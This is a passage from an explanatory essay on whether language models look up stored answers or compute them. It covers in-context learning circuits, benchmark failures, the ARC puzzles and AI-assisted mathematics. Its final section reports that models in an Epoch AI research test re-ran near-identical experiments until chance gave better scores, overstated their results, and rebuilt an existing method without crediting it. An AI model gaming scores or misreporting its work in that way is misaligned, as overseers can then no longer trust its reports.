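where σ² is the variance of the noise. The other, ridge regression, ignores the training lists and chooses the **w** that minimises

(sum of squared errors on the prompt's examples) + σ² |**w**|².

Suppose each list has just one number, training included only 1 and 3, and the examples in the prompt fit 5. The recall method predicts as if the number were 3, the closest value from training, while ridge regression predicts as if it were nearly 5.

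Transformers trained on up to about 64 lists behaved like the recall method and did badly on new lists. With more lists, they moved towards ridge regression. Further training on the same lists made a transformer rely more on recall if the number of lists was below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 (16,384 and 32,768), but above that threshold it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower error on the training tasks.

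Lack of storage does not obviously explain the switch. The transformer had roughly 1.6 million parameters, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it could have stored 2^15 lists with about 20 bits for each number. To check whether it was recalling the lists imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues blurred the recall method's lists by whatever amount worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat the recall method.

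Doubling the length of the lists, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers, only doubled the threshold each time. A system that relied on finding a similar stored list would need exponentially more stored lists as the length grew. It is unclear what the threshold would be for language, since nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text.

### Recalling a chain or counting transitions

The regression experiments compared outputs but did not examine how the transformers produced them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy did both in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026), using Markov chains, which move from state to state at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They generated K chains, each a random table of the probabilities of moving between ten states. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from these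 chains, then tested them on sequences from new chains.

They compared the transformers with four ideal predictors:

| Predictor | What it takes from the prompt | What it predicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency counting | How often each state occurs | Those frequencies |
| Transition counting | How often each state follows the current one | Those frequencies |
| Recall by frequency | How often each state occurs | The stored chains that fit best |
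| Recall by transition | How often each state follows each other state | The stored chains that fit best |

Take a simpler case with three states and the sequence A B A B A C A B A. Frequency counting gives state t the probability

(occurrences of t + 1) / (length of sequence + number of states).

The added 1 keeps states that have not occurred yet from getting a probability of zero. A has occurred five times in nine, so its probability is 6/12, or 50%, although A has never followed A. Transition counting uses only the four moves away from A:

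(times t followed the current state + 1) / (moves from the current state + number of states).

B followed A three times, so its probability is 4/7, or 57%, and A's is only 1/7.

The recall methods calculate how likely each stored chain is to have produced the sequence, then average the chains' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the network has stored two chains that always return to A from B or C. In the first, A leads to B 70% of the time and to C 20% of the time, and in the second the figures are swapped. The sequence is about 12 times as likely under the first chain, so recall gives B a 66% probability after A.

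Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit for each predictor. They removed one connection at a time to find which ones mattered, then checked that the networks kept much of their performance with only those connections.

For frequency counting, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and an MLP layer turns the average into a prediction. Recall by frequency starts with the same average, but the MLP layers combine it with the current state to retrieve the probabilities of a stored chain.

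Transition counting uses an induction head. The first attention layer labels each state with the one before it. The second finds every earlier occurrence of the current state and averages the states that came next, rather than copying just one.

In recall by transition, the first attention layer also supplies each state's predecessor, but then the first MLP layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP layer combines the average with the current state to predict the next one:

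**φ** = average of **λ**(previous state, state) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current state, **φ**).

Here **λ** and ψ stand for what the two MLP layers compute. The researchers call **φ** a task vector because it identifies the chain. When they replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the transformer predicted the next state using the second chain's probabilities, even though the sequence in the prompt had not changed.

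Which circuit a transformer ended up with depended on K:

| Number of chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Frequency counting, then recall |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Frequency counting, then transition counting, eventually recall |
| Above about 7,000 | Frequency counting, then transition counting permanently |

The lower threshold depends on whether the transition-counting circuit forms before the network memorises the chains. The circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer as their number grows. With K at 94, some transformers formed an induction head and others never did, depending only on their random starting weights. Slowing the circuit's formation roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by labelling each sequence with the chain it came from, raised the threshold about tenfold.

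Between the two thresholds, the network learns the general method first and memorises later, which is the reverse of grokking. Recall eventually takes over because it needs less evidence, since a network that has stored the right chain only has to recognise it. With 128 chains, ideal recall by transition is close to its best after about 100 states, while transition counting needs around 10,000 to do as well.

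The upper threshold seems to come from limited capacity, mainly in the last MLP layer, which has to turn task vectors into the right probabilities. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long transformers with fewer chains took to start memorising, and another method gives about 5,000.

In a stripped-down network with no induction head, a recall-type circuit learned to predict new chains nearly as well as transition counting does, provided that the task vector was large enough and there were many training chains. Finding a task vector in a language model would therefore not show that the model had memorised the task.

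### Symbols that change their meaning

The networks that learned modular addition could store an angle for each number because each symbol always meant the same number. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, prevented this by giving the symbols new meanings in every prompt. They used groups, which are sets with an operation that obeys certain rules. The hours of a clock with addition are one example. Each prompt listed facts about one or more groups, written with the same 16 symbols, and the transformer had to complete the last fact.

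Suppose a group consists of k, b and f, and the prompt contains the facts bk = b and bb = f. Combining b with different elements always gives different results, so bf can't be b or f and must be k. In the next prompt, k might belong to another group or stand for a different element of the same one.

Given enough facts in the prompt, the transformer was nearly always right, even when the prompt contained neither the fact it had to complete nor its reverse (here fb). It did about as well on groups of eight elements that it had not trained on. When it could copy an answer, a single attention head did most of the copying. Otherwise it could use elimination, as in the example, or recognise the element that leaves others unchanged (here k).

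The transformer was right only about 60% of the time when it had to combine several facts in a chain. It failed on sets whose operations obey no rules, though no method could do well there without copying. It had learned procedures that work for groups in general and could apply them to symbols whose meaning it had to infer.

### Stored programs and new ones

Chollet's version of the lookup claim is that a language model stores millions of small programs and fetches one to suit the prompt. This describes some of these results well. It fits recall by transition almost exactly, because the network uses the sequence to identify a stored chain, then applies that chain's probabilities to the current state.

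But the lookup only selects the procedure, and the network still has to compute the answer. Chollet himself distinguishes the part of a prompt that is the key to a program from the part that is the program's input.

Transition counting and ridge regression fit the idea of a stored program even less well, because the network stores one procedure for working out what the task is instead of a program for each task. A defender of Chollet's view could reply that this procedure is also a stored program. That is true, but any network with fixed weights can only run procedures that its weights make possible, just as a pocket calculator can only run those its circuits make possible. If every learned procedure counts as a stored program, then saying that a network runs stored programs doesn't explain much about how it works.

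Chollet's more interesting reply is that fetching programs is different from making new ones. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he argued that a system limited to "memorize, fetch, apply" can't adapt to novelty, however many programs it has. In the interview with Patel, he treated the difference as a matter of degree. He said that language models combine a huge number of stored programs in very shallow ways, and that a model's state doesn't adapt to the task while the model runs. The task vectors are evidence against this last claim, because they are part of the network's state and differ from task to task.

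*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) tested whether language models can combine a familiar procedure with an unexpected extra step. The researchers gave six models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and then asked for 3 + 3. They kept the expected answer, 7, out of the examples so that the models could not copy it. All six models could learn to give answers that were one too high, and they improved with more examples.

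In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, they traced the extra step to a mechanism much like an induction head, except that it copies a change to be made rather than a token. After "1 + 1 =", the model predicts 2, but the prompt continues with 3. Some heads record this discrepancy at the position of the 3. At the final "=", other heads retrieve it and shift the new answer from 6 to 7.

With 16 examples, Gemma answered 86% of these altered sums as intended. The researchers then replaced the output of six of the retrieving heads with their output on ordinary sums, and Gemma gave the ordinary total 100% of the time instead of one more. Replacing six random heads had little effect. When the researchers added the output of nine retrieving heads to prompts that only asked Gemma to repeat a number, its prediction shifted to the next number up.

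A program stored specifically for off-by-one sums would not explain why the model still adds correctly when the extra step is removed. Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism in other tasks, including addition in base 8 and a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet. The model therefore combines separate, reusable parts in a way that probably appeared rarely, if ever, in its training text.

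This is still a modest combination, because adding and counting up by one are both very familiar. Gray's transformer also had to combine known operations in new pairs, and it succeeded only about half as often on those as on familiar pairs. Both results fit Chollet's description of shallow recombination better than they fit a claim that models can't recombine at all.

Chollet himself concluded in 2024 that OpenAI's o3 had overcome the limitation, after it did well on his ARC puzzles. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but he speculated that it searches through possible chains of thought, each in effect a new program written in ordinary language, and then follows the one it selects. He still saw a weakness in such programs, because a computer can't run them and check the result as it can with ordinary code. Another model has to evaluate them instead, and its evaluation may be wrong on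 unfamiliar problems.

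## How do models do on problems unlike their training data?

A system that only returns or blends stored examples should fail on a problem that resembles none of them. Much of the behavioural evidence for the lookup view consists of such failures, which researchers reported between 2023 and 2025. The models they tested are now several generations old, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. Neither kind of result is conclusive by itself, because a model can have learned a method and still make errors when applying it, and a system can reach a new answer in more than one way.

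### Multiplying in pieces

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on problems with many dependent steps, including long multiplication. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. With more digits, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

To test whether lack of practice explained this, they trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions didn't change this. They also trained the model far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, in runs of which one cost $50,000, to see whether it would grok multiplication as small networks grok modular addition. It still failed on the larger problems.

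Dziri and colleagues broke each problem into single steps to find out what the model had learned. For 7 × 49, the steps are 7 × 9 = 63 (write 3, carry 6), then 7 × 4 = 28, then 28 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. A piece of the computation is an intermediate result together with all the steps leading to it. When the model's answer was right, these pieces occurred much more often in the training problems than when it was wrong. They concluded that the models match and join pieces of training problems instead of applying a general procedure.

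A system that applied the right procedure but made occasional mistakes could show the same correlation. Pieces with zeros and small digits may be more common, and they may also be easier because they involve less carrying. The failure on larger problems is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion.

Dziri and colleagues also found that the model's answers often did not come from its written working. When it multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size not included in its training problems, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working that contained an error. They suspect that the model had memorised many of the products from its original training text. It might also have computed them internally by a different method from the one it wrote out, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with sums.

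Their theoretical argument has had more influence on later disputes. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a mistake, the chance of getting n steps right is

(1 − ε)^n.

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of getting every step right is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. But the same is true of anyone who makes mistakes at that rate and doesn't check their work, including a person who understands multiplication perfectly.

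### New names and numbers

A gentler test keeps the problem and changes its details. GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, and its test questions may have ended up in models' training data by accident. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. It also added harder versions with two extra conditions, and versions with a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The models wrote out their working each time.

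| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The models kept most of their accuracy on the new versions. A table of stored questions and answers would get almost none of them right, since changing the numbers usually changes the answer. Still, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions, which suggests that some had trained on them. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

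Researchers disagree about how much these smaller drops matter. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that the drops are not statistically significant under a more suitable test. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the assumptions behind that test but accept that the result follows from them.

Nobody disputes that adding an irrelevant remark to a maths question can lead models to the wrong answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

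The kiwi mistake looks more like the result of a heuristic than of a lookup. The models did every calculation correctly, but followed a rule that every number in a question must be used in a calculation. The rule works for nearly all school problems, and a pupil in a hurry might follow it too.

The least affected model, o1-preview, was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Later reasoning models have solved much harder problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how they won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AFP reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so a model can't have stored the answers.

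### Inputs longer than any in training

GPT-3's trouble with larger multiplications is an example of poor length generalisation, where a model trained on short problems fails on longer ones of the same kind. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that models of every size still had this weakness after further training on short problems. The models did much better when they were shown worked examples in the prompt and wrote out their own steps.

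A lookup table would fail on inputs longer than any in its training data, but so would many procedures. A transformer has to keep track of token positions, and if no training example is longer than 20 tokens, it hasn't been trained to handle position 21. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) trained small transformers to copy a string of symbols or to flip each symbol to its opposite. Just beyond the trained length, nearly every answer was wrong, but only because the networks stopped too early. The symbols they did produce were correct. They had apparently learned the operation, but had also learned to stop by a certain point. When the task was to reverse the string, even the partial answers were wrong.

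*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) found that transformers trained from scratch on certain tasks, such as counting, could handle inputs far longer than any they had trained on. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, got transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training. This required the right format for the digits and the right way of encoding positions, and even then success varied widely with the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that under an idealised form of training, transformers should handle longer inputs on a large family of tasks. Their theory also predicted on which tasks transformers succeeded or failed in experiments. Whether a transformer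 can handle longer inputs therefore depends heavily on how well its design suits the task, so failure on them is weak evidence that it is a lookup table.

Leading models still have a related limit. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to reconstruct a random formula one term at a time. Each term is 1 if certain input bits are all 1, and the output is the XOR of the terms that are switched on. The model receives the terms found so far and a batch of examples, and has to find the next term.

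Suppose the only known term is "bits 1 and 2". In one example, bits 1, 2 and 3 are 1, bit 4 is 0, the known term and the next one are both switched on, and the output is 0. The known term contributes 1. An XOR of two values is 0 only if they are equal, so the next term must also contribute 1 and so can't include bit 4. More examples narrow it down further. With hundreds of known terms, the model has to work out what each one contributes to every example before it can learn anything about the next term.

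With 15 known terms, one leading model of 2026 got 10 out of 10 right and another got 6 out of 10. With 255 known terms, the first got 1 out of 100 and the second got 0. When the models could write and run code, their accuracy no longer collapsed, and one test with code gave 44 correct answers out of 50.

The formulas were random, so the answers could not have come from training text, and the next term could not be guessed from the known ones. A model that gets 10 out of 10 must therefore have a method. Koplow and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difficulty of doing so much computation token by token. The models could still write the method as a program for a computer to run.

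### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute about such collapses began in June 2025, when a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

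The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size. Ordinary language models matched or sometimes beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both failed completely on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less working, although most had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

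Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models had stopped and written that this was to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

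Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers, but kept their conclusion. They replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could have run out of space. They also set DeepSeek-R1 to always choose its most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed.

The early mistakes rule out lack of space as the main cause, but they don't show that the model lacked the method. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average, however long the full solution is. The chance of finishing is then 73% with five disks, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the system works the same way throughout. The real pattern was less regular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but its first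 mistake came after move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve.

Lawsen's test shows that the models failed at carrying out the moves, but not that they had worked out the method for themselves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and as the Apple team notes, solutions are probably in the training data, so a model could write the program from memory.

Comparing the puzzles is more useful for the lookup question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this is because larger River Crossing problems are rare on the web. Lawsen emphasises that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas some other puzzles require a search. The two explanations are compatible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran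 both puzzles and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks but, when tested only on solvable crossings, could solve some with more than 100 pairs. Those solutions are unlikely to be on any website. But large crossings need a bigger boat, which Shojaee and colleagues consider a different and less suitable puzzle, so the failure with three pairs remains unexplained.

### Three versions of ARC

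Chollet designed his ARC puzzles so that stored answers would be useless. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out what a new grid will look like after the same change. The change might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the test puzzles private.

Scores stayed low for years. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best result on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition, still short of the 85% target. Much of the gain came from using a network to guide a search through possible programs, and from adjusting a network's weights on each puzzle's own examples before answering. Both techniques go beyond the kind of model Chollet had criticised, which has fixed weights and answers without searching.

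In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 that used an unusual amount of computation scored 87.5%. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Chollet calling this "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities", but disputes that o3 is a general intelligence.

A second, harder version of the benchmark brought scores back down. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives these results from May 2025:

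| System | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (2020 competition) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| ARChitects (2024 competition) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |

Its creators consider scores below 5% on the second version little more than noise. From these numbers, a critic could reasonably have said that o3 had learned the style of the first version and not a general skill. But in February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the second version. Developers can generate similar puzzles for practice, which may explain part of the rise, although practising on other puzzles doesn't give a model the rule for a new one.

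The third version replaces the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019, intended to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out what the goal is. It also measures how quickly a system learns. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each completed level is

(actions the human baseline needed / actions the AI needed)².

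If the human baseline is 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. A system that completed every level but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system can't learn the games. In March 2026, people could complete all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1%. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) cites a report that Claude Opus 5 has since set a new record.

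The change in the benchmark reflects a change in Chollet's argument. After o3, he accepted that some systems can adapt to a new task, and ARC now measures how much experience they need to do so. That is a serious question about intelligence, but it is different from whether they look up answers, because a fixed table could not learn the rules of an unfamiliar game however many moves it made.

### The network and the system around it

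When o3 solves a puzzle or a model writes code to reconstruct a formula, the network is only one part of what produces the answer. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, using the earlier ones as input for the later ones. The surrounding software may let the model run programs, or may run many attempts in parallel and discard those that fail a check.

A lookup table can do far more when it is combined with memory that can be read and written. In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine with a paper tape and a table of rules, such as "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". The table can be short. With the right table and enough tape, such a machine can carry out any computation that a modern computer can. Each step is a lookup, but the machine as a whole runs an algorithm.

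Someone could therefore accept all the recent successes and still hold that each forward pass merely looks up the next step. This claim is much weaker than saying that the model looks up answers, and it has its own problems. A table can list every case for Turing's machine, which reads one symbol at a time from a small alphabet, but a language model has to continue a long text that has probably never existed before, and must first find which parts of it matter. Experiments on single forward passes, such as the one that swapped Texas for California, also show that the model uses intermediate results before it writes anything.

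The same distinction limits what one can conclude from failures. Koplow and colleagues' models collapsed when they worked only in text, but not when they could run code. The Apple team ruled out tools because, they argued, using software to get an answer does not demonstrate understanding. That is sensible for testing what a model can do in text alone, but it provides little evidence about what a complete system can solve.

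### New mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

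On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt.

These results rule out the possibility that the systems returned stored answers. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the training data contained no proof of it. For some of the less famous problems, an old paper might have contained a solution that nobody had noticed, but that can hardly account for hundreds of results. Blending the nearest stored examples is not a promising explanation either. A picture can be slightly wrong and still be recognisable, but Lean rejects a proof with even one wrong step.

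They also show why the argument about accumulating errors does not apply to a system that checks its work. If one line in a million contained an error that nobody caught, the chance that all 17 million lines were correct would be about 1 in 24 million. Lean catches such errors, so the system can retry from the point where it failed.

The results are compatible with the view that the systems recombine known techniques. In a sense they must be, because every line of a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, as in proofs by people. The hard part is finding the right combination among an enormous number of useless ones. A system can do this with good judgement about what to try, or with less judgement and a lot of search. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received, and a finished proof does not show how many attempts came before it. The role of people also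 varies. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in words that Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The kinds of problems that AI solves might offer a clue to how it solves them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers considered this in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), written in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One of these, the construction of a non-sofic group, had been among the most important open problems in group theory. Gowers observed that language models could prove difficult theorems, but that almost all the most famous problems they had solved involved finding a counterexample, a single object that disproves a general claim. The Jacobian conjecture and the unit distance conjecture were also settled this way.

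This pattern would suit a system that proposes many candidates and tests them. But Gowers warned that it is hard to say exactly what counts as a counterexample, and he correctly expected the account to date quickly. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is a general claim. Gowers had also argued that if language models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. OpenAI's manuscripts appeared two months after he made that argument.

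### Right for the wrong reasons?

Doubts about what these systems are doing persist despite their successes. In the first of two pieces for Quanta Magazine, John Pavlus describes the whiplash of reading that AI reasoning is an illusion and then that AI has solved a famous research problem in one attempt. His essay defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another, and leaves open whether a model's chain of thought is reasoning or only text that resembles it. In 2023, models gave correct answers to multiplication problems despite errors in their working, which shows that the doubt is reasonable.

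In the second piece, Quanta Magazine's interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She also argues that AI is an "alien intelligence" and that researchers should study it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. One of the interview's cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The horse was actually watching for small movements that people made when it reached the right number.

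The comparison with Clever Hans is a good warning about benchmarks, where a model may pick up unintended cues to an answer that somebody already knows. It fits new mathematics less well. Investigators found that the horse failed when his questioners didn't know the answers, and nobody knows the answer to an open problem. Mitchell's broader point still holds, since we learn little from a correct proof about how the model found it.

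### Reinventing a training method

A test by the research group Epoch AI gave a much less favourable result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method for language models that would beat a strong existing method. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have trained on it. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

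GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. The gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that the model had access to. Owen and Bye report that Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and overstated the originality and success of their results in their write-ups.

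This is roughly what the critics would predict. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but fell back on what they had learned in training. Two newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Remembering the method helped, but Astra still fell short of the original result. The other, Fable 5.1, also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly.

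The test covers only one invention, however, and compares the models with a human success that Epoch AI chose after the fact. It doesn't measure how often a human team with the same budget would have come up with something as good.

It also differs from the mathematical problems in how a system finds out whether an idea works. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that AI agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that in much AI research it isn't. Lean can check exactly whether a proof is correct, as often as needed. A training experiment takes hours of processor time and returns a score that varies by chance, so a system that proposes many ideas and keeps the ones that pass can easily keep ideas that scored well only by chance.
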